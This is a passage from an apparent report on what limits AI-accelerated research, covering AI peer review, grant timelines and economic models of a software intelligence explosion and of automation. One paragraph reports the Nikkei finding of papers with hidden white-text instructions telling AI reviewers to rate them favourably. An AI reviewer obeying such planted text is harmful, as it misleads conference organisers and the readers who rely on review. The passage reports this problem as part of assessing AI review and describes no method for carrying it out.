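Suppose 10 of 100 papers contain a fatal error. An AI reviewer catches nine of them and wrongly flags nine of the 90 sound papers. If experts check only the 18 flagged papers, they do less than a fifth of the work of checking all 100 and miss one flawed paper. Organisers can safely rely on this only if they know how few errors the AI misses. They can find out by planting errors in papers, as the AAAI team did, but somebody has to keep repeating the test as the models and the papers change.

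Authors also have a strong incentive to fool the reviewer. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers with hidden instructions, some in white text, for AI systems to review them favourably. Organisers can remove hidden text fairly easily, but legitimate use of checking tools is harder to deal with. If an author runs a tool before submission and fixes everything it flags, only the errors it cannot detect remain, so the conference learns little by running the same tool again. Jayaram and colleagues warn that such tools may hide the obvious signs of a weak paper and leave human reviewers with more work.

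A single AI reviewer would also make the same mistakes on thousands of papers. Human reviewers are inconsistent, but because they make different mistakes, an author whose good paper is rejected by one conference can try another.

Many reviewers are already using AI, with or without permission. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated. If that is even roughly right, four reviews per paper overstates the human attention each paper received. ICML set up two policies for 2026, one banning AI in reviewing and the other allowing limited use (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, 2025). The organisers later rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 reviewers who had broken the rules (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). Better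 evidence on permitted use may come from an experiment NeurIPS designed for 2026, which randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended access or with guided access.

### Waiting for money

Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that biomedical grants take 12 to 18 months from application to award, and that most proposals need to be revised and resubmitted first. Part of the wait comes from fixed review schedules. On NIH's standard schedule of three rounds a year, an application sent in early June goes to reviewers in October or November and to an advisory council in January, and the project can start in April at the earliest.

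Blekhman argues that a grant decision within four weeks would do more for a project than much faster data analysis. If a scientist waits 15 months for a grant and then works for three years, cutting the wait to one month makes the project 1.4 times as fast, counting the wait. But an established laboratory usually has one grant running while it applies for the next, so the wait delays the new project but doesn't leave the laboratory idle. Faster decisions also wouldn't let a funder with a fixed budget pay for more projects. They matter most when a surprising result opens a direction that no current grant covers, which would happen more often if discovery sped up.

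Funders can decide quickly if they want to. Fast Grants, a privately financed programme for Covid-19 research, promised decisions within 48 hours when it opened in April 2020. But it offered fairly small sums in an emergency, so it took on less risk than an agency awarding millions over five years.

Lotteries save effort in a different way, by sparing reviewers from ranking proposals that are nearly equal, which the NeurIPS experiment suggests they do poorly anyway. Since 2022 the British Academy has awarded its small research grants by lottery among applications that reviewers considered good enough. Reviewers still have to screen out the bad ones, and anyone who enters more often has a better chance of winning. If AI makes applications almost effortless to write, a lottery will need to limit how many each person can submit.

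Applications have also become less informative now that they are easier to write. A clear, well-argued proposal used to be a sign of a capable applicant, but Google DeepMind reports that funders can no longer rely on that sign. Britain's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. Interviews are harder to delegate to AI, though they take more of the experts' time and may favour experienced scientists.

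### Facilities, registries and credit

Governments and public research bodies control many of the laboratories that could test more ideas. Google DeepMind proposes that they rent out bench space and equipment time, as the US Department of Energy's national laboratories already do for outside users. The National Science Foundation's network of automated laboratories would add similar capacity. Unless a shared facility has plenty of spare time, it too needs a review panel to decide whose experiments to run.

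A public registry of untested hypotheses would help laboratories with free capacity find something to test, and would keep two groups from unknowingly testing the same idea. Journals or funders could run one cheaply. But scientists have little reason to give away their best ideas, and AI could add thousands of poor ones in a day, so the registry would need a way to credit contributors and a good way to rank hypotheses.

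Universities and funders reward papers far more than shared resources. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, describe an effort that took 329.5 hours over six months to make nine cancer-imaging datasets compatible. Work like this can support research for decades but counts for little in hiring and promotion.

AI may be making the imbalance worse. A study by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, discussed in cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent. More productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner, but a committee that counts papers will favour AI users either way. In *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, Schaffner and Torgler (2026) propose assessing scientists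 partly on records of the choices they made and the alternatives they rejected. This would give assessors more to read, and Schaffner and Torgler accept that AI can also produce convincing explanations.

### Which delays are worth keeping?

The main argument for slow review is that it makes results more reliable. Authors who expect critical readers have a reason to check their work, and people outside the field can treat publication as a rough sign that experts found the work credible. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study suggesting that the drug hydroxychloroquine was harming Covid-19 patients, and the World Health Organization paused part of a trial. Outside scientists soon questioned the hospital data, the company that had supplied the data refused to give auditors full access, and the authors retracted the study within two weeks of publication. Haste may have contributed, but reviewers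 seldom ask for raw data even when they have months, so a longer review might also have missed the problem.

Checking protects quality, but a paper can wait for months without anyone reading it. Some institutional limits are therefore close to Goldratt's policy constraints, which come from an organization's rules rather than its capacity, while others produce information that people would miss if the limits were removed.

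| Limit | Who could change it | What it provides | If submissions double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual deadlines and funding rounds | Conferences, funders | A chance to compare proposals side by side | The peak load doubles |
| Checking correctness | Conferences and journals, by using AI | Fewer errors for others to build on | AI can do much of the extra work, but people must test the AI |
| Judging importance | Experts in each field | Guidance on what to read and fund | Experts spend twice as long in total or half as long on each paper |
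| Number of awards | Governments and donors, through budgets | A ranking of proposals | The success rate halves |
| Ethics and safety approval | Universities, governments | Protection for patients, animals and staff | The queue grows unless committees approve standard procedures in advance |

Reviewers can assess research without holding it up if they approve it in advance. Blekhman gives the example of Capable, a San Francisco company that announced a laboratory able to go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Capable built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols beforehand and kept veterinarians on standby. It had to reorganise its work to benefit from the new technology, as factory owners did when they rearranged their machines around electric motors. A funder could similarly approve a laboratory's general programme once and let the scientists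 choose each experiment as results arrive.

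## Would computing power, data or time hold back automated AI research?

AI developers avoid many of the delays that hold up other scientists. They test most of their ideas on their own computers, and they can start using a better algorithm without waiting for a reviewer or a funder. Their research also improves the AI systems that help with it, which creates a feedback loop. If this loop accelerated progress without any new hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues describe as years of advances compressed into months or less.

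Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under high-level human supervision, up from about 1 percent early in the year. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models and covered 378 kinds of task, each weighted by the staff time it takes. By Amdahl's law, even if this 26 percent took no staff time, the staff could finish a project only 1.35 times as fast.

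A developer that automated all of its AI research would hardly run short of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on research that takes a person one working day. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, although the figure could be ten times too high or too low. Progress would then most likely be limited by computing power for experiments, data, or the time it takes to train a model.

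### When does the loop accelerate?

More researchers can produce more ideas, but progress may not speed up, because ideas become harder to find once the easy ones are gone. Economists express the balance between these two effects as the returns to research effort, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research, so the larger group needs the same time as before. If r is above 1, it needs less time, and progress accelerates. The table assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double the efficiency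 of training.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The values 1.2 and 1.9 are the lowest and highest central estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025 for three fields of AI research. The 90 percent ranges for the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last lies entirely above 1.

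Chan and colleagues average the central estimates to get an r of about 1.4, and calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months. However, the averaged figures imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which seems optimistic because researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the pace, the same r would give a tenfold acceleration after about 23 months.

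The estimates of r are also rough because Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting authors on published papers. The estimates leave out most improvements made after pretraining, so r could be higher. It could also be lower, because computing power grew quickly throughout the period studied and some algorithms work well only at large scale. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts that algorithmic progress might have been half as fast if training compute had stayed constant. That would halve r and bring all three central estimates below 1.

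### Two answers from the same data

Developers also need experiment compute, the computing power they use to test research ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can replace it. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how the mix of compute and researchers changed as their relative prices changed.

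The answer depends on whether the developer needs more computing power in general or specifically needs to run experiments on models close in size to its largest ones.

| | At first | Some years later |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute, relative to researchers' pay | 1 | 0.1 |
| Compute per researcher | 1 | 100 |
| Compute needed for one large experiment | 1 | 100 |
| Price of one large experiment | 1 | 10 |
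| Large experiments per researcher | 1 | 1 |

Compute became ten times cheaper, and the developer bought 100 times as much of it per researcher. That implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2, so compute and researchers look like substitutes. But large experiments became ten times more expensive, and the developer still ran as many of them per researcher as before. That implies a σ of 0, as if nothing could replace large experiments.

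The real data show the same reversal. Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of 2.58 when they count compute and −0.10 when they count large experiments. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Data or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
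| Only 2020 and later | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices adjusted differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, so in that test compute and researchers are complements. The practical difference is small at first. With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, a σ of 0.89 would still let progress become up to about 300 times as fast.

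If σ is above 1, an intelligence explosion requires only that r is above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If ideas did become easier to find in this way, a fixed team of people could already have set off an explosion.

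Their data cannot show which model is right. Few developers publish what they spend on experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every developer always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption also fixes the number of large experiments, which makes the second estimate especially fragile. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year is quite different, with final training runs using only about 10 percent of research compute. An error that stayed constant over time would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed would affect both estimates. Accounting for model size did reverse the result, which favours the second model, because it should have made little difference if researchers needed only compute.

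### What evidence would decide between them

The best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making this cheaper by varying the amount of AI labour instead of hiring people. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

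However, a doubling may be too small to give a clear answer. If the two inputs have equal weight, doubling the researchers alone raises output by 33 percent when σ is 0.5 and by 47 percent when it is 2.58. Few managers could guess accurately enough to tell these apart. With ten times as many researchers, output would rise 1.8-fold when σ is 0.5 and 4.6-fold when it is 2.58. AI labour makes such a large increase affordable, so developers could now run an experiment that would have been impractical with human staff.

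Developers could also test the assumption behind the second model by trying the same ideas on small and large models. If the ideas that work best on small models also work best on large ones, researchers can skip most large experiments. The evidence so far is mixed. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small models. But Kaplan and colleagues drew wrong conclusions partly because they used small models, and small-scale tests would also have understated the transformer's advantage.

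### Could AI researchers need less compute?

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that compute would soon stop a software intelligence explosion. They cited a study of American manufacturing that estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital at about 0.7. If the same value applies to labour and compute in AI research, and the two have equal weight, unlimited labour could make progress at most six times as fast.

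In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling. Economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, while an explosion would multiply AI labour by many thousands. Abundant AI researchers could also save compute in ways that have no equivalent in factories, by running smaller experiments, choosing and designing them better, stopping unpromising ones early and speeding up every piece of code. And the factory studies measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one. If that is right, better researchers alone would reach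 Epoch AI's ceiling, though nobody has observed such a situation.

More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability with the same number of chips, which weakens the argument for a bottleneck. But if researchers have to test their ideas on models about as large as the developer's best one, greater efficiency does not increase the number of experiments they can run, because the largest training run and the experiments would still need as much compute as before.

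Davidson replies that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the number of researchers grew over the same period, which may have made up for the drop in experiments, and because much of the measured progress came from algorithms that needed the growing compute.

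Davidson thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 times today's pace or higher. Limited compute would then barely slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop the later ones. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times as much training compute in less than a year.

### Where the calculation starts

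All of these ceilings also depend on how scarce researchers are today compared with compute. Users of the CES formula have to assume this scarcity, because the formula does not determine it. With σ at 0.71, the ceiling is sixfold only if labour and compute start with equal weight. If labour has 90 percent of the weight, unlimited labour could make progress 316 times as fast, and if it has 10 percent, only 1.3 times as fast.

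By the same formula, a company with today's chips but only a hundredth of today's research labour would progress at about 4 percent of today's pace, and unlimited labour would speed it up about 144-fold. The formula limits today's companies to a sixfold gain, which implies that they already have most of the researchers they can use. That may be true, but it would be a coincidence, since nobody chose the present number of researchers with such a ceiling in mind.

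Cost shares give some indication of the weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. Using that weight lowers the ceiling from sixfold to 2.8-fold, though researchers' share of the cost of research as a whole may differ. High salaries for top researchers and constant demand for more chips also suggest that adding more of either input still helps.

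### Does a shortage of data stop the acceleration?

In the 2026 article for Forethought, Davidson argues that limited data would slow an explosion but not prevent it from accelerating. The quantity of text matters less than it seems, because better software lets models reach the same ability with less data as well as less compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Davidson considers two other problems more serious.

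One possible constraint is the quality of the data. So far, developers have improved it by drawing on what people already know or have made. Once AI systems are better than the best experts, improving the data further requires creating better examples than any that exist, which takes more thinking and compute.

Davidson calls the other problem the paradigm tax. Today's AI systems understand the transformer because they have read millions of explanations, discussions and programs that use it. When they invent its successor, no such material will exist for it. AI systems still need far more examples than people do to learn something new, so a few AI-written papers will not be enough. Systems that matched human researchers on today's methods could therefore fall behind them again on methods invented by AI. Developers could address this by having AI write a large and varied set of examples for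 each new technique, or by finding ways for AI to learn from fewer examples.

Davidson's main claim is that these problems delay every stage by about the same proportion. If the first stage of an explosion would have taken four months and the second one month, they might instead take six months and one and a half months. Progress would be slower but would still accelerate. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

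The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the delay staying proportional. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the handicap grew by about a third with every doubling, it would cancel the acceleration. This could happen if each new technique built on earlier AI inventions, so that AI systems had more unfamiliar material to learn at each step. A fixed delay would also limit the pace of adoption. If writing and testing the training examples for a new technique always took a month, developers could adopt at most one such technique a month, however quickly AI invented them.

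The handicap might also shrink. Once AI systems learn from as few examples as people do, a short description will be enough to teach them a new technique, and the paradigm tax will disappear. Davidson adds that training data in some fields is already close to the level of the best experts. If progress in those fields has not slowed, running out of human examples must have little effect.

Data may matter more before an explosion than during one. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from, but few records of how good researchers choose their next project. Davidson thinks this shortage could significantly delay the full automation of AI research.

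### Can progress outrun a training run?

A new training method improves automated researchers only after someone has used it to train a model. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest training runs can take three months or more. If every generation of automated researchers needed a run that long, there could be at most four generations a year, even if the next design were always ready when a run ended.

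The time needed for training runs would become a limit early. In the calculation that leads to a tenfold acceleration in 17 months, the third doubling of efficiency takes 2.6 months and the ninth takes about two weeks. From the third doubling onwards, efficiency would double in less time than a three-month training run takes, so a model would be out of date before its training ended.

Developers can avoid part of the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. They can give it further training on new tasks, better tools or more computing time per problem, and use the improved version in research at once. Software that runs the same model on fewer chips also helps immediately, because the available chips can then run more copies of it as AI researchers.

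More efficient training can also shorten training runs. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a developer can match the old model in nine days instead of 90, or train for a month and get a model that would previously have taken about 300 days. Training time therefore does not set a fixed minimum on the time between generations, but a developer that wants new generations sooner has to accept a smaller improvement in each. Davidson expects that a very fast intelligence explosion would require developers to use less compute for each run. They would then lose some of the gains from algorithms that work best at large scale.

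Experiments that depend on each other's results can cause similar delays, as they do in biology. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much these delays would slow AI research.

### If some tasks still need people

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, AI does all of the research. Two other recent models start from partial automation, so they are easier to compare with what developers report today.

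Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI has to speed up research for the loop to sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and assume that r is about 1. They estimate that tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. To keep the pace from falling, that gain has to roughly triple research output, so they put the threshold at about 15 percent per point.

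The actual figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported in the spring of 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable benefit, so each point raised their productivity by about 9 percent on average. The true figure may be lower still, because engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their work is only part of research. However, later points have probably raised productivity more than earlier ones.

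Cunningham and colleagues do not reserve a fixed share of tasks for people. If AI cannot do some essential task, such as judging which direction is promising, each further point on their index raises research output by less, so an acceleration could be short-lived. For example, if two processes each use half of the training compute and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law implies that overall efficiency can at most double.

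METR found signs of such a limit in July 2026 when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people could keep making progress at about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup. The result for agents comes from a single run, so it is suggestive at best.

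*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people slow the rest of the research, and if only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

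Tadepalli assumes that the share of tasks only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. To estimate how fast it shrinks, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work still left to people.

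People can also move to the tasks that AI cannot do, which considerably raises the ceiling on research productivity. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, research could become about 370 times as productive even if a tenth of tasks always needed people. With a σ of 0.3, the ceiling would be about 27 times. These figures assume that any researcher can do any of the remaining tasks, which is doubtful if those tasks require rare judgement.

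An explosion requires the returns on capability and on efficiency to both exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceeded 1 in 49 percent of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. The simulations leave out experiment compute and treat a wide range of published estimates as plausible, so 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion.

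| | Tasks that only people can do | Experiment compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | None after full automation | Not in the calculation, but listed as a possible limit | Pace rises tenfold in about 1.5 years if r stays near 1.4 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | No set share, but they can weaken the loop | One of the inputs to research | The loop does not yet sustain itself |
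| Tadepalli | A share that shrinks but never reaches zero | Left out | Both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations |

Whitfill and Wu also assume that AI can fully replace human researchers, so the limit they find comes from experiments and not from tasks that need people.

The rate at which efficiency improves accounts for more of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result than all the other inputs together. The estimates Tadepalli combines range from about 9 percent a year, for improvements that work equally well at any scale, to a factor of 3.2 a year, for the falling cost of running models. At the lowest rate, the return on efficiency would be only about 0.1 and an explosion would be impossible. Efficiency might improve faster than that if compute stopped growing and researchers had to look for methods that need less of it.

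## How far could automated thinking speed up research as a whole?

AI developers test most of their ideas on the same kind of chips that run AI models. In most other fields, AI could take over the thinking, but people would still have to build instruments, grow cells and wait to see whether patients recover. The speedup in those fields depends on how much of the work AI does not take over, and on whether better thinking can reduce the need for that work.

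### A model with three quantities

Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones) divides research into tasks, from choosing a question to analysing the results, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He then calculates how much progress a laboratory makes per dollar spent. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks, measured by the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. Most of the examples use a σ of 0.5.

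The gain from a small improvement in AI depends only on how research money is spent. If machines account for a share s of spending, making them 1 percent more productive speeds up progress by s percent, because it frees s percent of the budget for other uses. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes to things other than labour, so making all of them 10 percent more productive would speed up progress by about 3 percent. Much of that third pays for buildings and materials, so better AI alone would add less.

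Large improvements bring diminishing gains, because AI's tasks become so cheap that they hardly affect the budget. With σ at 0.5, the model gives

speedup = 1 / (R + (1 − R)/√k)²

where R is the share of today's spending that goes to tasks AI does not improve, and k is how many times more work a dollar buys on the other tasks. As k grows without limit, the speedup approaches 1/R². If every input except labour became infinitely productive, R would be two-thirds and progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of those inputs, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

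The ceiling formula used earlier in this report gives 1.5 for the first case. Benjamin Jones gets 2.25 because the laboratory spends the money it saves on hiring 1.5 times as many people. One laboratory can do this, but all laboratories could do it at once only if there were more scientists to hire.

AI adds much more if it also takes over tasks people do now. Suppose all machines are infinitely productive. Progress becomes four times as fast if they take over a quarter of people's tasks, and 225 times as fast if they take over nine-tenths. A tenfold speedup requires them to take over slightly more than half, however intelligent the AI is.

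### Mathematics and drug development

Benjamin Jones expects AI to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, but perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics. For example, a mathematics institute might spend 90 percent of its budget on people and 10 percent on computing. If AI took over the computing and nine-tenths of the people's work, the remaining tasks would cost 9 percent of today's budget. A drug company might spend 80 percent of its budget on laboratory work and trials. If AI took over only the other 20 percent, the remaining tasks would still cost 80 percent of today's budget.

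| Work a dollar buys on AI's tasks | Speedup in mathematics | Speedup in drug development |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 7 | 1.3 |
| 100 times as much | 31 | 1.5 |
| Unlimited | 123 | 1.6 |

Going from 100 times to unlimited makes mathematics four times faster still, but adds almost nothing for the drug company.

The model measures progress per dollar and leaves out waiting time. A trial that follows patients for a year takes a year whatever it costs, so the drug company might save even less time than money. The figures also describe only the initial speedup, and the long-run gain is smaller if ideas get harder to find as a field advances.

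The evidence for a σ of about 0.5 is indirect. It comes from a 2019 study of hundreds of fields of science and technology, in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated σ from differences in the people who did the research. Thinking may be a better or worse substitute for experiments than one researcher is for another.

Slow progress in one field can also limit the benefits of gains in another. To live much longer, people would need better treatments for heart disease and dementia as well as cancer. Benjamin Jones calls the combined problem a double bottleneck, because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back health or the economy as a whole.

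### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks that American businesses have needed since at least 1950, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. The average estimate rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The list excludes tasks that appeared after 1950, such as repairing computers, so the 81 percent figure may overstate how much of today's work machines do.

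They find that freezing automation in 1950 would have removed at least 87 percent of later productivity growth in private business, because σ is low. Machines would have kept improving at the same old tasks, but those tasks would have become so cheap that machines' share of income would have fallen from 35 percent in 1950 to almost nothing by 2023, and further improvements would then have hardly raised productivity. The actual share in 2023 was 42 percent.

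The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points, and the calculation no longer shows that automation mattered much. With σ at 0.5 instead of 0.3, freezing automation removes 134 percent of growth, so productivity would have fallen.

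They simulate a future economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. In one projection, automation continues at its past pace, and in the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has.

| | Continuing the past | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in productivity growth | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
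| Economic growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Explosion | None for at least 75 years | Around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

A single number measures how strongly ideas, output and automation reinforce each other. Growth eventually explodes if this number is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1, provided the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero. The number is 0.95 in the first projection and 2.06 in the second. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, a slightly higher estimate of past automation would change the first projection's long-run outcome from steady to explosive growth, though growth would still accelerate very slowly.

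These figures come from the version of 29 March 2026, which has the warning "the numbers may change" on its cover. By May, Charles Jones's slides showed growth reaching 13 percent in the fast projection. The National Bureau of Economic Research published a later version, *Past Automation and Future AI*, on 23 November.

Charles Jones (2026) writes in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of a journal article, that economic growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates almost all weak links. After finishing the article, he took leave from Stanford and joined the AI company Anthropic as a paid employee on 30 June 2026.

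### Do Coey's objections hold?

Coey was responding to an earlier draft, in which output was only 4 percent higher by 2040, but the objections also apply to the March version. Coey is right that Jones and Tonetti's equations don't let inventors target bottlenecks. But inventors also had good reasons to target them between 1950 and 2023, and the measured rate of automation already includes their successes, so this objection matters mainly if AI makes bottlenecks easier to solve than they used to be.

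Coey also notes that the model does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. The model assumes that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy and is automated at the same pace. That assumption is a serious weakness for forecasting research, because AI can now prove theorems but cannot look after a confused patient overnight.

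AI might also make new ideas easier to find. Coey suggests that it could reduce wasted effort and help scientists build on earlier work. Jones and Tonetti already assume that doubling research doubles the flow of new ideas, which leaves little room for gains from reducing wasted effort. Helping scientists build on earlier work could matter a great deal, because they also assume that each doubling of the stock of ideas cuts the flow from the same research to a quarter. If AI softened this so that the flow only halved, the number that determines whether growth explodes would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4.

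Two other objections concern how people and machines work together. Coey would add digital workers to the model, but the model already counts a program that can do a person's task as a machine, so the disagreement is about how soon such programs will be able to do most tasks. Coey also objects to the assumption that people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task. Jones and Tonetti partly address this by splitting half-automated tasks into smaller ones, but their model still leaves out tools that make people better at the tasks only people can do. Such tools would ease the bottleneck without removing it.

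### The case for a large acceleration

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much and how soon being smarter helps with a task. He lists five limits on those returns: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. But he expects AI to get around most of them over time, and predicts that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

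His main evidence is the history of great discoveries in biology. A small number of scientists made most of them, often several each, which suggests that talent was scarce. Some discoveries also came long after they had become possible. Researchers first noticed CRISPR sequences in bacteria in the 1980s, but nobody turned them into a gene-editing tool for about 25 years. However, successful scientists also attract more money, equipment and staff, so their record does not show the effect of talent alone.

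William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year and that AI's grows more than 500 times as fast, or roughly 25-fold a year. Once AI's effort matches that of all human researchers, the combined total would grow far faster than it does now.

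A rough calculation supports this argument. At 5 percent a year, research effort grows about 130-fold in a century. Making a century's progress in a decade would take about ten times as much effort at every stage, or 1,300 times today's effort by the end of the decade. AI effort that grew 25-fold a year would pass that level in its third year. But in an ordinary century, laboratories, instruments and budgets grow along with the number of researchers. The argument therefore holds only if thinking can replace much of this growth or robots can build the laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI and robots to expand physical production rapidly, which they call an industrial explosion.

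*weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Charles Jones, takes a similar view. It predicts general-purpose robots by about 2030 and economic growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. A shortage of energy would still cap output if σ were below 1, so the post is not quite right that σ will stop mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. But machines can relieve an energy shortage by building power stations, whereas they cannot quickly increase the number of people.

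### Can thinking loosen the other limits?

Both sides could accept Benjamin Jones's formula and still disagree about how much AI could speed up the drug company's research. The company's 1.6-fold ceiling assumes that researchers learn as much from each dollar spent on experiments as they do today. If AI made each of those dollars m times as productive, the ceiling would be about 1.6 × m. Doubling the yield of experiments would then allow a threefold speedup, and raising it tenfold would allow an almost 16-fold speedup. A tenfold speedup requires m to be 6.4.

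One way to raise the yield is to choose better experiments. In the earlier table of drug candidates, raising a laboratory model's correlation with results in patients from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the best candidate's chance of working from 4 to 13 percent. Each trial would then produce about three times as many successful drugs, so m for trials would be about three. AI can look for better predictors in existing patient data, but for many diseases somebody still has to collect the data that would show which predictors are right.

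Simulation can replace some experiments completely. The United States stopped test explosions of nuclear weapons in 1992, and for decades afterwards its scientists relied heavily on simulations to judge whether the weapons would still work. They could check these against more than a thousand earlier tests, and they also built expensive laboratories for new measurements. Drug researchers have no comparable record for most diseases, and they do not understand the human body well enough to calculate a drug's effects from basic physics.

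Cheaper instruments can have a much larger effect, as the 150,000-fold fall in the cost of sequencing shows. AI could help design such instruments sooner, but engineers would still need to build prototypes and find out why they failed.

Robots would ease the shortage of skilled laboratory workers, especially if they could work in any ordinary laboratory and not only carry out standard procedures, but they would not make cells grow faster.

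Administrators could remove some delays without any new technology, as they did for the Covid-19 vaccines. AI cannot make a committee that meets three times a year meet every week, but faster discovery would give the people in charge a stronger reason to change its schedule.

### Limits that would remain

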